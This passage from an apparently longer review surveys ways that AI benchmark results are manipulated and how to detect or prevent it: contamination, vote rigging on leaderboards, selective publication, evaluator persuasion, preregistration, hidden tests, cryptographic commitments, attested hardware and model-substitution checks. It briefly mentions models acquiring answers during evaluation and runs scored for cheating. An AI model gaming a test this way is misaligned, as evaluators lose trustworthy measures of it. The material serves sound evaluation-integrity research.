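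Searching the training data directly is more informative, but it usually requires the developer's cooperation. *K2-Horizon* (2026) searched its own training data for any run of eight words or word fragments that matched an item from 208 benchmarks, and removed the matching documents only for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. Outsiders can search Olmo 3's training data because it is public. In it, Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark that Olmo's developers report. The developers have since corrected the error. The contamination was probably accidental, since a developer that wanted to hide it would hardly have published the evidence.

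*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that contamination in closed models should often be recorded as "unknown". It adds that a model may acquire an answer during the evaluation, by finding it online or in the test's own files. To detect this, an outsider would need the record of what the model did during the run, because analysing the training data would not reveal it.

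### Voters with unusual patterns

On a public leaderboard, the analyst can ask whether a voter picks one model more often than other people do in the same match-ups. Under the null hypothesis, the voter's choices follow the usual probabilities, which a Bradley-Terry model can supply. If *x* is 1 when the voter picks the suspected favourite and 0 otherwise, and *q* is the usual probability of that choice, then

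*z* = Σ(*x* − *q*) / √Σ*q*(1 − *q*)

measures the excess in standard deviations. The analyst needs a record that links each person's votes, which usually only the leaderboard's operator has.

An honest voter who sees the same model 20 times, always against equally good rivals, should pick it about 10 times. The probability of picking it all 20 times by chance is about one in a million. The threshold for flagging voters has to be strict, because a leaderboard with 100,000 honest voters would wrongly flag about 5,000 of them at a p-value of 0.05. This makes bias hard to detect in short records, since even a voter who picks a model five times out of five would do so by chance 3% of the time.

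A careful manipulator can be harder to detect by voting honestly most of the time. A record of 14 out of 20 votes for the favored model has a p-value of 0.06 and would not attract attention on its own. But each account then adds only about 4 extra votes instead of 10, so the manipulator needs two and a half times as many accounts.

The operator can respond by pooling the votes of accounts that seem connected, for example because they joined at the same time. If 250 accounts each favoured the model in 14 of 20 votes, their combined total would be 28 standard deviations above the expected number. The manipulator therefore has to hide the connection between the accounts as well as each account's voting pattern.

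A positive result shows only that a voter or group is unusual. Hungarian speakers may honestly prefer a model that writes good Hungarian, and a news story can bring in many enthusiasts of one product on the same day. Comparing voters with others who ask similar questions would remove some of these false alarms. Arena removes votes with unusual patterns, but outsiders without the voters' records can't check how many of those votes were dishonest.

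### Results that seem to be missing

Other sciences have developed tests for selective publication, and analysts could adapt at least three of them to AI.

The simplest method is to look for bunching at a threshold. In a narrow band around a pass mark, honest results should fall on either side about equally often. If 24 published scores lie within a point of the mark and 18 of them are above it, the p-value is about 0.01. The pollution readings in Gujarat also bunched, just below the legal limit. But few AI benchmarks have a pass mark. The nearest equivalent is a rival's score, and a developer may reasonably keep improving a model until it beats that score. Published results would then bunch just above it even if the developer hid nothing.

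A second test compares the leads reported on small and large benchmarks. The null hypothesis is that a model's reported lead doesn't depend on the size of the test. If two equally good models each solve half of all problems, and one model's developer publishes a comparison only when its own model is ahead, the average published lead will be 5.6 points on tests of 100 items and 1.1 points on tests of 2,500, because chance differences are larger on small tests. The test statistic is the slope of the lead against its standard error. Selective publication can produce a positive slope, but one may also arise because small benchmarks tend to cover more specialised skills, at which the model may really be better. Analysts also need the uncertainty of each result, and Angulo and colleagues note that benchmark reports rarely give it.

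The third test uses independent results for the benchmarks a developer left out. Suppose rivals usually report ten benchmarks and a developer reports only six of them. Outside testers run all ten and find that the developer's model comes first on five, all among the six it reported. If the omissions were unrelated to performance, the chance of this would be 2.4%. The developer may still have a good explanation, such as faults in the four missing benchmarks.

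Researchers seem to have hardly applied these tests to AI benchmarks. Wohnig and colleagues warn about selective reporting and automated voting but propose no statistical test for either. Angulo and colleagues audited 41 documents and found that only 13% reported how much effort went into drawing out the model's abilities. That figure measures disclosure, not whether the missing information was unfavourable. A typical release includes only a dozen or so benchmarks, so the tests would also have little power to detect moderate selection. They would work better if developers registered their planned evaluations in advance.

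### Signs of a hidden persuader

A developer that persuades an evaluator by choosing a favourable test may leave no false or missing numbers for the other methods to detect. In *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, Mensch (2026) asks whether an analyst could infer persuasion from the evaluator's choices. The paper's null hypothesis is that a persuader exists, so the analyst can rule persuasion out but can't prove it.

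The analyst must know the evaluator's prior, how bad it considers each mistake, and how often it approves safe models and unsafe ones. The analyst uses these to work out the share of safe models among those approved and among those rejected, which Mensch calls the revealed posteriors.

His first condition requires each choice to be the best one at its revealed posterior. If the evaluator should approve a model only when it is more than 50% likely to be safe, at least half of the approved models must be safe. The second condition assumes that a persuader runs a test only when this serves the persuader better than leaving the evaluator at its prior. Beliefs that sometimes stay at the prior should therefore be unable to reproduce how often the evaluator makes each choice for safe models and for unsafe models.

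The conditions are easier to follow in the running example, with a prior of 30% and a threshold of 50%.

| Test | Safe models among those approved | Safe models among those rejected | Consistent with a persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all safe and 3/7 of unsafe models | 50% | 0% | Yes |
| Perfect test | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Passes 90% of safe and 20% of unsafe models | 66% | 5% | No |
| Passes everything, but the evaluator believes it is strict | 30% | None rejected | No |

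The third test violates the second condition, because someone could produce the same verdicts by leaving about 17% of the rejected models at the prior of 30% and proving the rest unsafe. Mensch shows that no sender who strictly gains from testing would choose such a test, whatever their goals.

The first two rows show that a positive result proves little. Even a perfect test, which gives the evaluator everything it needs, produces results that fit a persuader who wants correct verdicts. When the evaluator always faces the same options, any test that never fails a safe model is consistent with some persuader, as long as the approvals are justified. The conditions rule out more when the evaluator's options vary, for example if it can sometimes grant a limited release.

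In the last row, the developer has lied about the test's error rates and the evaluator approves every model. Only 30% of the models are safe, so approval is not the best choice and the first condition fails. The analyst would correctly conclude that this isn't Bayesian persuasion, even though the influence is worse. An evaluator may also fail the conditions with no developer involved if it updates badly, which the martingale test can reveal.

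AI evaluations rarely supply the necessary data. Nobody knows for certain which released models were truly safe, evaluators seldom state their prior or how heavily they weigh each kind of mistake, and few comparable models come up for a decision. The closest fit is probably a judge model that marks thousands of answers to questions with a reliable answer key. The analyst would know which answers were correct and how often the judge accepted correct and incorrect ones, but would still have to assume the judge's prior and how it weighs a wrong acceptance against a wrong rejection.

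## Test procedures that expose influence or make it harder

Outsiders who look for influence in published scores have to guess about unseen runs and unreported settings. A cooperative evaluator or developer can remove much of this guesswork by changing how it runs the test, though each procedure restricts only some of an interested party's choices.

| Procedure | What it prevents or exposes | What it leaves open |
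|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Changing the rules or dropping results after seeing scores | Private runs before registration, a biased plan |
| Varying the parts | A result that depends on one harness, prompt, task set or judge | Options missing from the comparison, contamination |
| Hidden random tests | Training only for the known test | Favouritism by whoever holds the items |
| Commitments | Swapping the items or the model later | Biased items chosen beforehand |
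| Proofs and attested runs | False claims about which model got which score | A poor test, unpublished runs |
| Substitution checks | Serving a different model from the tested one | Changes too small to detect |
| Disclosure | Hidden settings and conflicts of interest | The bias itself |

### Preregistration

A preregistration is a plan that an evaluator deposits in a time-stamped repository before collecting results. Researchers in medicine and psychology use such plans to discourage selective reporting. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts the idea to AI with a six-phase protocol: goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and conclusions. The evaluator registers the plan at the end of the planning phase and can either publish it or show it only to trusted reviewers.

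To limit influence, the plan should settle:

- the model's exact version, host and reasoning setting
- the test items, or the rule for drawing them
- the harness, with its tools, budget and number of retries
- the judge's version, instructions and rating scale
- which runs to exclude, and how to score cheating and technical failures
- how to combine scores, including how many attempts count
- which results to publish, and by what date, whatever they turn out to be

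The rule on cheating alone can matter a great deal, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

Evaluators may depart from the plan, but the final report should list and explain each change. The most useful entry gives the result both with and without the change. If a server fault stops some problems from running, for example, the evaluator can report the score under the planned rule and under the one it now thinks fairer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who refine a protocol to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Han and Kim followed this practice in their preregistered study of judge models when they reported dropping a judge they had planned to use.

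A time stamp on a registered plan shows only that the plan existed by that date. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, lists deviations from its plan in a separate section and states that the plan was registered before the paper was posted. That date alone doesn't show whether the plan came before the analysis. The problem is worse for a developer, because it can run its model privately and then register the plan that worked. Carro and colleagues call this "post-registration" and argue that outside feedback discourages it, since a reviewer may demand changes that the developer hasn't tried.

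Another defence is to register the whole procedure in advance and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* to make it harder for researchers who label data with a language model to adjust the prompt until they get the result they want. In one test, models labelled peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The team counted every "AI" label as wrong because the reviews predate widely available chatbots. When a combination of prompt and settings produced such labels for at least 3% of reviews, it failed to do so on the next model 73.9% of the time. The failure rate was 72.7% in another test, where models judged which of two days' meals had fewer calories. The team then preregistered the experiment and waited for a new model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven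 combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one.

The calorie result is weaker evidence than it looks. A combination counted as successful if it favoured the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs, and a model that guessed at random would do that 31% of the time. A combination that succeeded by luck would therefore fail on the next model 69% of the time, which is close to the reported figure. The review result is less affected by this problem, because the correct rate there is zero.

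An AI evaluator could use the same method to choose its judge by committing to use the first suitable model released after registration. Nobody could then have chosen instructions or trained the tested model to suit that judge. The plan would need strict rules about which judges qualify, and the evaluator would have to wait for one to be released. The evaluator can't choose the tested model this way, because a relying party wants to know about a particular model, but test items written after registration would offer similar protection.

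Preregistration seems rare in AI evaluation. Reuel and colleagues included a preregistration link field in their reporting format and found it empty for all 635 benchmarks, although this may be partly because the format is new.

### Varying the parts

An evaluator can also run every reasonable combination of harness, prompt, task set and judge, and report all the results. For example, if it tests models A and B with two harnesses and two judges, it would report both models' results for all four harness-judge pairs.

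| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness 1 | A 70, B 66 | A 68, B 65 |
| Harness 2 | A 74, B 71 | A 69, B 73 |

Model A leads model B by 3 or 4 points in three of the four combinations of harness and judge and trails by 4 in the other, for an average lead of 1.5 points. If A's developer could choose one combination to publish, it would pick harness 1 and judge 1. B's developer would pick harness 2 and judge 2, which changes the gap by 8 points. An evaluator that started with harness 1 and judge 1 and changed one part at a time would miss the reversal, because it occurs only when both parts change. An evaluator that tested all four combinations would find it and could then investigate why B does well there. For example, B's developer may have supplied both the harness and the judge.

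The number of combinations grows faster than the number of times the tested model has to run. Three harnesses, five prompts, four task sets and three judges give 180 scores from only 15 runs, because all three judges can mark the same saved answers and the evaluator can recalculate the score for each task set. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* supplies 839,000 labelled items for this last step, which let an evaluator see how a ranking changes with the mix of items.

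Some of the spread will be chance, so the evaluator also needs to repeat runs without changing anything. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one configuration on a 95-task benchmark, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and an average of 69.4%. If two harnesses had each run only once on this benchmark, a ten-point gap between them would mean little.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) combines both kinds of check. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions. On a scale where 50 means the models are level, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 53.5 under the default instructions. It lost that lead, scoring 49.4, under instructions that removed the judge's reasoning and some other steps. Most of the changed verdicts became ties.

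Repeating the default instructions changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts but moved the overall score by only about a point, because changes in each direction mostly cancelled out. This instability matters less for comparing two models than for flagging dangerous answers from single verdicts. Still, even a small change in score can affect a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Three identical runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models, so a developer could have gained four places by running the test again. Yorke recommends choosing a few alternative setups in advance, repeating each one, and reporting both the change in score and the share of verdicts that changed.

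Reporting a range of possible ranks would also help. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) does this for 15 models on a general-knowledge benchmark, using 100 versions of the prompts. On an algebra section, the data couldn't separate any of the models.

An interested party can still influence the result by choosing which combinations count as reasonable. If B's developer added three close copies of the combination that B wins, B would lead in four of seven combinations instead of one of four. Publishing every score makes this easier to notice, and it would be safer for someone with no stake in the result to approve the list beforehand. Varying the combinations also can't reveal an advantage present in all of them, as when a model has memorised the items.

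### Hidden random tests

A developer that knows which abilities a test covers has a reason to neglect the others, even if it never sees the items. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, model this as a game. Each task *f* has a weight *μ*(*f*) that reflects its importance to society, and model *θ* scores *f*(*θ*) on it. The evaluator wants the developer to build the model with the highest value of

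*u*(*θ*) = Σ *μ*(*f*) × *f*(*θ*),

but it knows only some of the tasks. The developer wants the highest published score.

Their first theorem concerns a fixed test set that the developer knows in advance. If the evaluator doesn't know every task, for any such test there is a possible set of tasks and weights under which the developer's best choice is worse for society than another available model. The developer gains nothing from improving untested abilities, because they don't affect the published score. The theorem doesn't imply that harm always follows. For example, training for a programming test may improve reasoning elsewhere.

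The proposed remedy is to draw one task at random from a hidden set and publish the score on it. The developer then does best by preparing for the tasks it thinks the set contains. If it believes the evaluator might test an ability, it may work on that ability even when the evaluator can't test it.

Suppose programming and safety matter equally, but the evaluator can test only programming. The developer's limited training budget lets it choose any pair of programming and safety scores whose squares add up to 1.

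| Test | Programming score | Safety score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published programming test | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Hidden test that the developer thinks is 60% likely to cover programming and 40% likely to cover safety | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Best model for society | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The second theorem limits how much society can lose under the hidden test:

loss ≤ 4*B* × TV(*μ*, developer's belief),

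where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between the true weights and the developer's beliefs. It is 0.1 in the example, so the limit is 0.4, although the actual loss is only about 0.01. If the distance reaches 0.25, the limit is *B*, which no loss can exceed anyway. The theorem is therefore informative only when the developer's beliefs are already fairly close to what society needs.

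Each round of testing also shows the developer more of what the evaluator can test. If the evaluator reveals *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds, and there are *N* tasks in total, the limit becomes

loss ≤ 4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + *N*).

This version assumes that the developer starts with accurate beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule. With 400 tasks and 8 revealed per round, the limit after ten rounds is 0.67*B*. With 32 revealed per round, it is 1.78*B*, which gives no protection. But revealing fewer tasks makes scores noisier. If a model's scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 8 tasks has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the average of 32 has one of about 3.5.

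The evaluator can counter this leakage by looking for abilities it has missed, perhaps through incident reports and audits, and adding tests for them. Truong and colleagues find that the faster it does this, the more it can safely reveal.

A simulation tested these predictions using the results of 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 13,542 test items in this data. A statistical model reduced the items to eight underlying skills, and the simulated evaluator knew only tasks that used four of them. A simulated developer that knew about all eight skills, and had enough sample tasks, came close to the best model for society under the random test. It fell short under a published test, however many tasks the evaluator included. Over 200 rounds without new tests, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more. When the evaluator corrected its gaps, the loss rose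 at first and then fell.

The simulated developer did exactly what the theory assumes, so this is evidence that the mechanism works as described, but it doesn't show that companies would respond the same way. Correction may also be slow in practice. According to Truong and colleagues, Stanford's HELM project added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

The main drawback of a hidden test, as with any private test, is that outsiders have to trust whoever holds the items. Here they must also trust that the draw was random. In an earlier paper, Truong and colleagues cite the US standards institute's tests of face-recognition software as a more trusted arrangement. The institute publishes its protocols and results but often keeps the data secret even after the test. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, also favours having impartial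 third parties hold the items. It adds that evaluators may have to withhold a large share of them, since developers can train on data modelled on the items that are released.

### Commitments, proofs and attested hardware

Cryptography can replace some of the trust placed in an evaluator. A hash function turns a file into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. An evaluator can hash its test items together with a long random number and publish the string before the test. If it later releases the items and the number, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the items haven't changed. The random number stops a developer from guessing an item and checking the guess against the string. To show that it selected items at random, the evaluator can hash a numbered list in the same way, then use the results of a later public lottery to choose items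 from the list.

A commitment doesn't show that the items are fair. Someone could also commit to twenty test sets and reveal only the one that gives the best score, unless a public log records all twenty under their name. Few people seem to use such commitments for AI evaluation. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, an appeal for funding to develop a standard format, puts adoption at close to zero, though its author has an interest in reporting low adoption.

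A developer can commit to a model in the same way, by publishing a hash of its weights. It can then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the weights, that the committed model gave certain answers to certain questions. If the calculation includes the scoring, the proof also covers the score. The obstacle is speed. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as orders of magnitude slower and uses special hardware instead.

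Their system relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. An audit has four steps:

1. The environment starts from published software. The hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded, which the developer and evaluator check.
2. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the evaluator uploads its encrypted test code and data. Neither sees the other's files.
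3. The environment runs the test and produces one overall score.
4. The hardware signs a record that links the hashes of the model, code and data to that score, and the environment publishes the record in a public log.

The same method can show that the tested model is the one people use. The service loads its model into another trusted environment, which compares the model's hash with the logged one and stops if they differ. Each reply then comes with a signed record that links it to the model and its score.

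Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran three benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model.

| | Trusted environment | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these prices, the trusted environment is about 48 times as expensive as the graphics processor. The paper's summary gives 21.7, but that is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the graphics processor. The researchers expect that graphics processors with built-in support for trusted environments could reduce the overhead to about five times. At the time, though, such environments couldn't span several graphics processors, which ruled out the largest models.

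The lower accuracy came mainly from compressing the model to fit in the available memory and from a difference in context length. Schnabl and colleagues' method lets a developer prove that a compressed model came from the full one, but the two can still score differently. A relying party would need to know which model it is using.

The system depends on the hardware maker's honesty and on the absence of security flaws, which researchers have found in similar products. It also doesn't guarantee that every result reaches the log. Attacks that shut a service down are outside the system's scope, so a host could presumably cut the connection before an unwelcome score appears. A signed score is still a poor guide to the model if the test is badly designed.

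### Checking which model the public uses

Without attested hardware, a relying party has to work out from a service's answers whether the service is running the tested model. The tested and released models can differ, as they did when Meta entered a customised version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists several possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a retrained variant, or a model from a different family. A provider may also substitute a model by accident.

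*CertClaim* (2026) describes three ways to check whether a service is running the model it claims to run. An auditor can compare how often the service and the claimed model give each answer to the same question. If the claimed model answers "blue" 60% of the time and the service does so in 50% of 400 attempts, the difference is about four standard deviations. The auditor can also look for a fingerprint, such as mistakes that one model repeats at the edge of its knowledge. For AI agents, the auditor can record which tool the model picks when several would do the same job.

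Honest changes can mislead all three tests. A new system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) could easily shift "blue" from 60% to 50% even if the model stays the same. Conversely, a retrained variant may pass the fingerprint test because it still resembles the claimed model more than any other. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that outsiders usually can't control the system's prompts or how it samples answers, and that checks based only on outputs are not very robust.

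The evaluator can save answers from the original test, repeat some of the questions later under the same settings, and compare the two sets of answers. The comparison is fairer if the developer discloses its settings and announces changes. The provider should not know which questions will be repeated, since it could route them to the tested model.

### Disclosure

ISED asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the model's settings, the uncertainty of the result and any conflicts of interest. If an AI model did the judging, they should give its version and instructions and say how much people checked its judgments. They may withhold dangerous material and test items that developers could train on, but should still describe how they made and validated the data. ISED also recommends confidence intervals for almost all results. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly,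 the 95% interval is 74% to 89%. This interval accounts for chance variation between similar questions, but not for the effect of choosing the harness or publishing the best run.

Evaluation Cards, a format from Reuel and colleagues, collects such details in one record. It shows what information is missing, what might hinder comparison and whether a result comes from the developer or someone else. Of about 50,000 results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a basic rerun, and 95.6% lacked the limit on answer length. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the requested documentation. The format sets no pass mark and no penalty for gaps, so it relies on readers to be suspicious of poorly documented scores.

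Complete disclosure may not correct a biased result. A developer could try two harnesses and publish only the higher score, with full details of the harness that produced it. Every statement in the report would be true, but a reader couldn't recover the lower score. Carro and colleagues warn that factsheets written afterwards can make questionable practices look respectable.

Readers can correct a score only if the disclosure includes how the developer selected it. For example, if a developer discloses that it published the best of ten equally good variants, readers can estimate the inflation and subtract it. They can't do this if an evaluator discloses only that the developer paid for the test. ISED expects a payment disclosure to help readers judge whether they need further independent testing, but a second result is seldom available.
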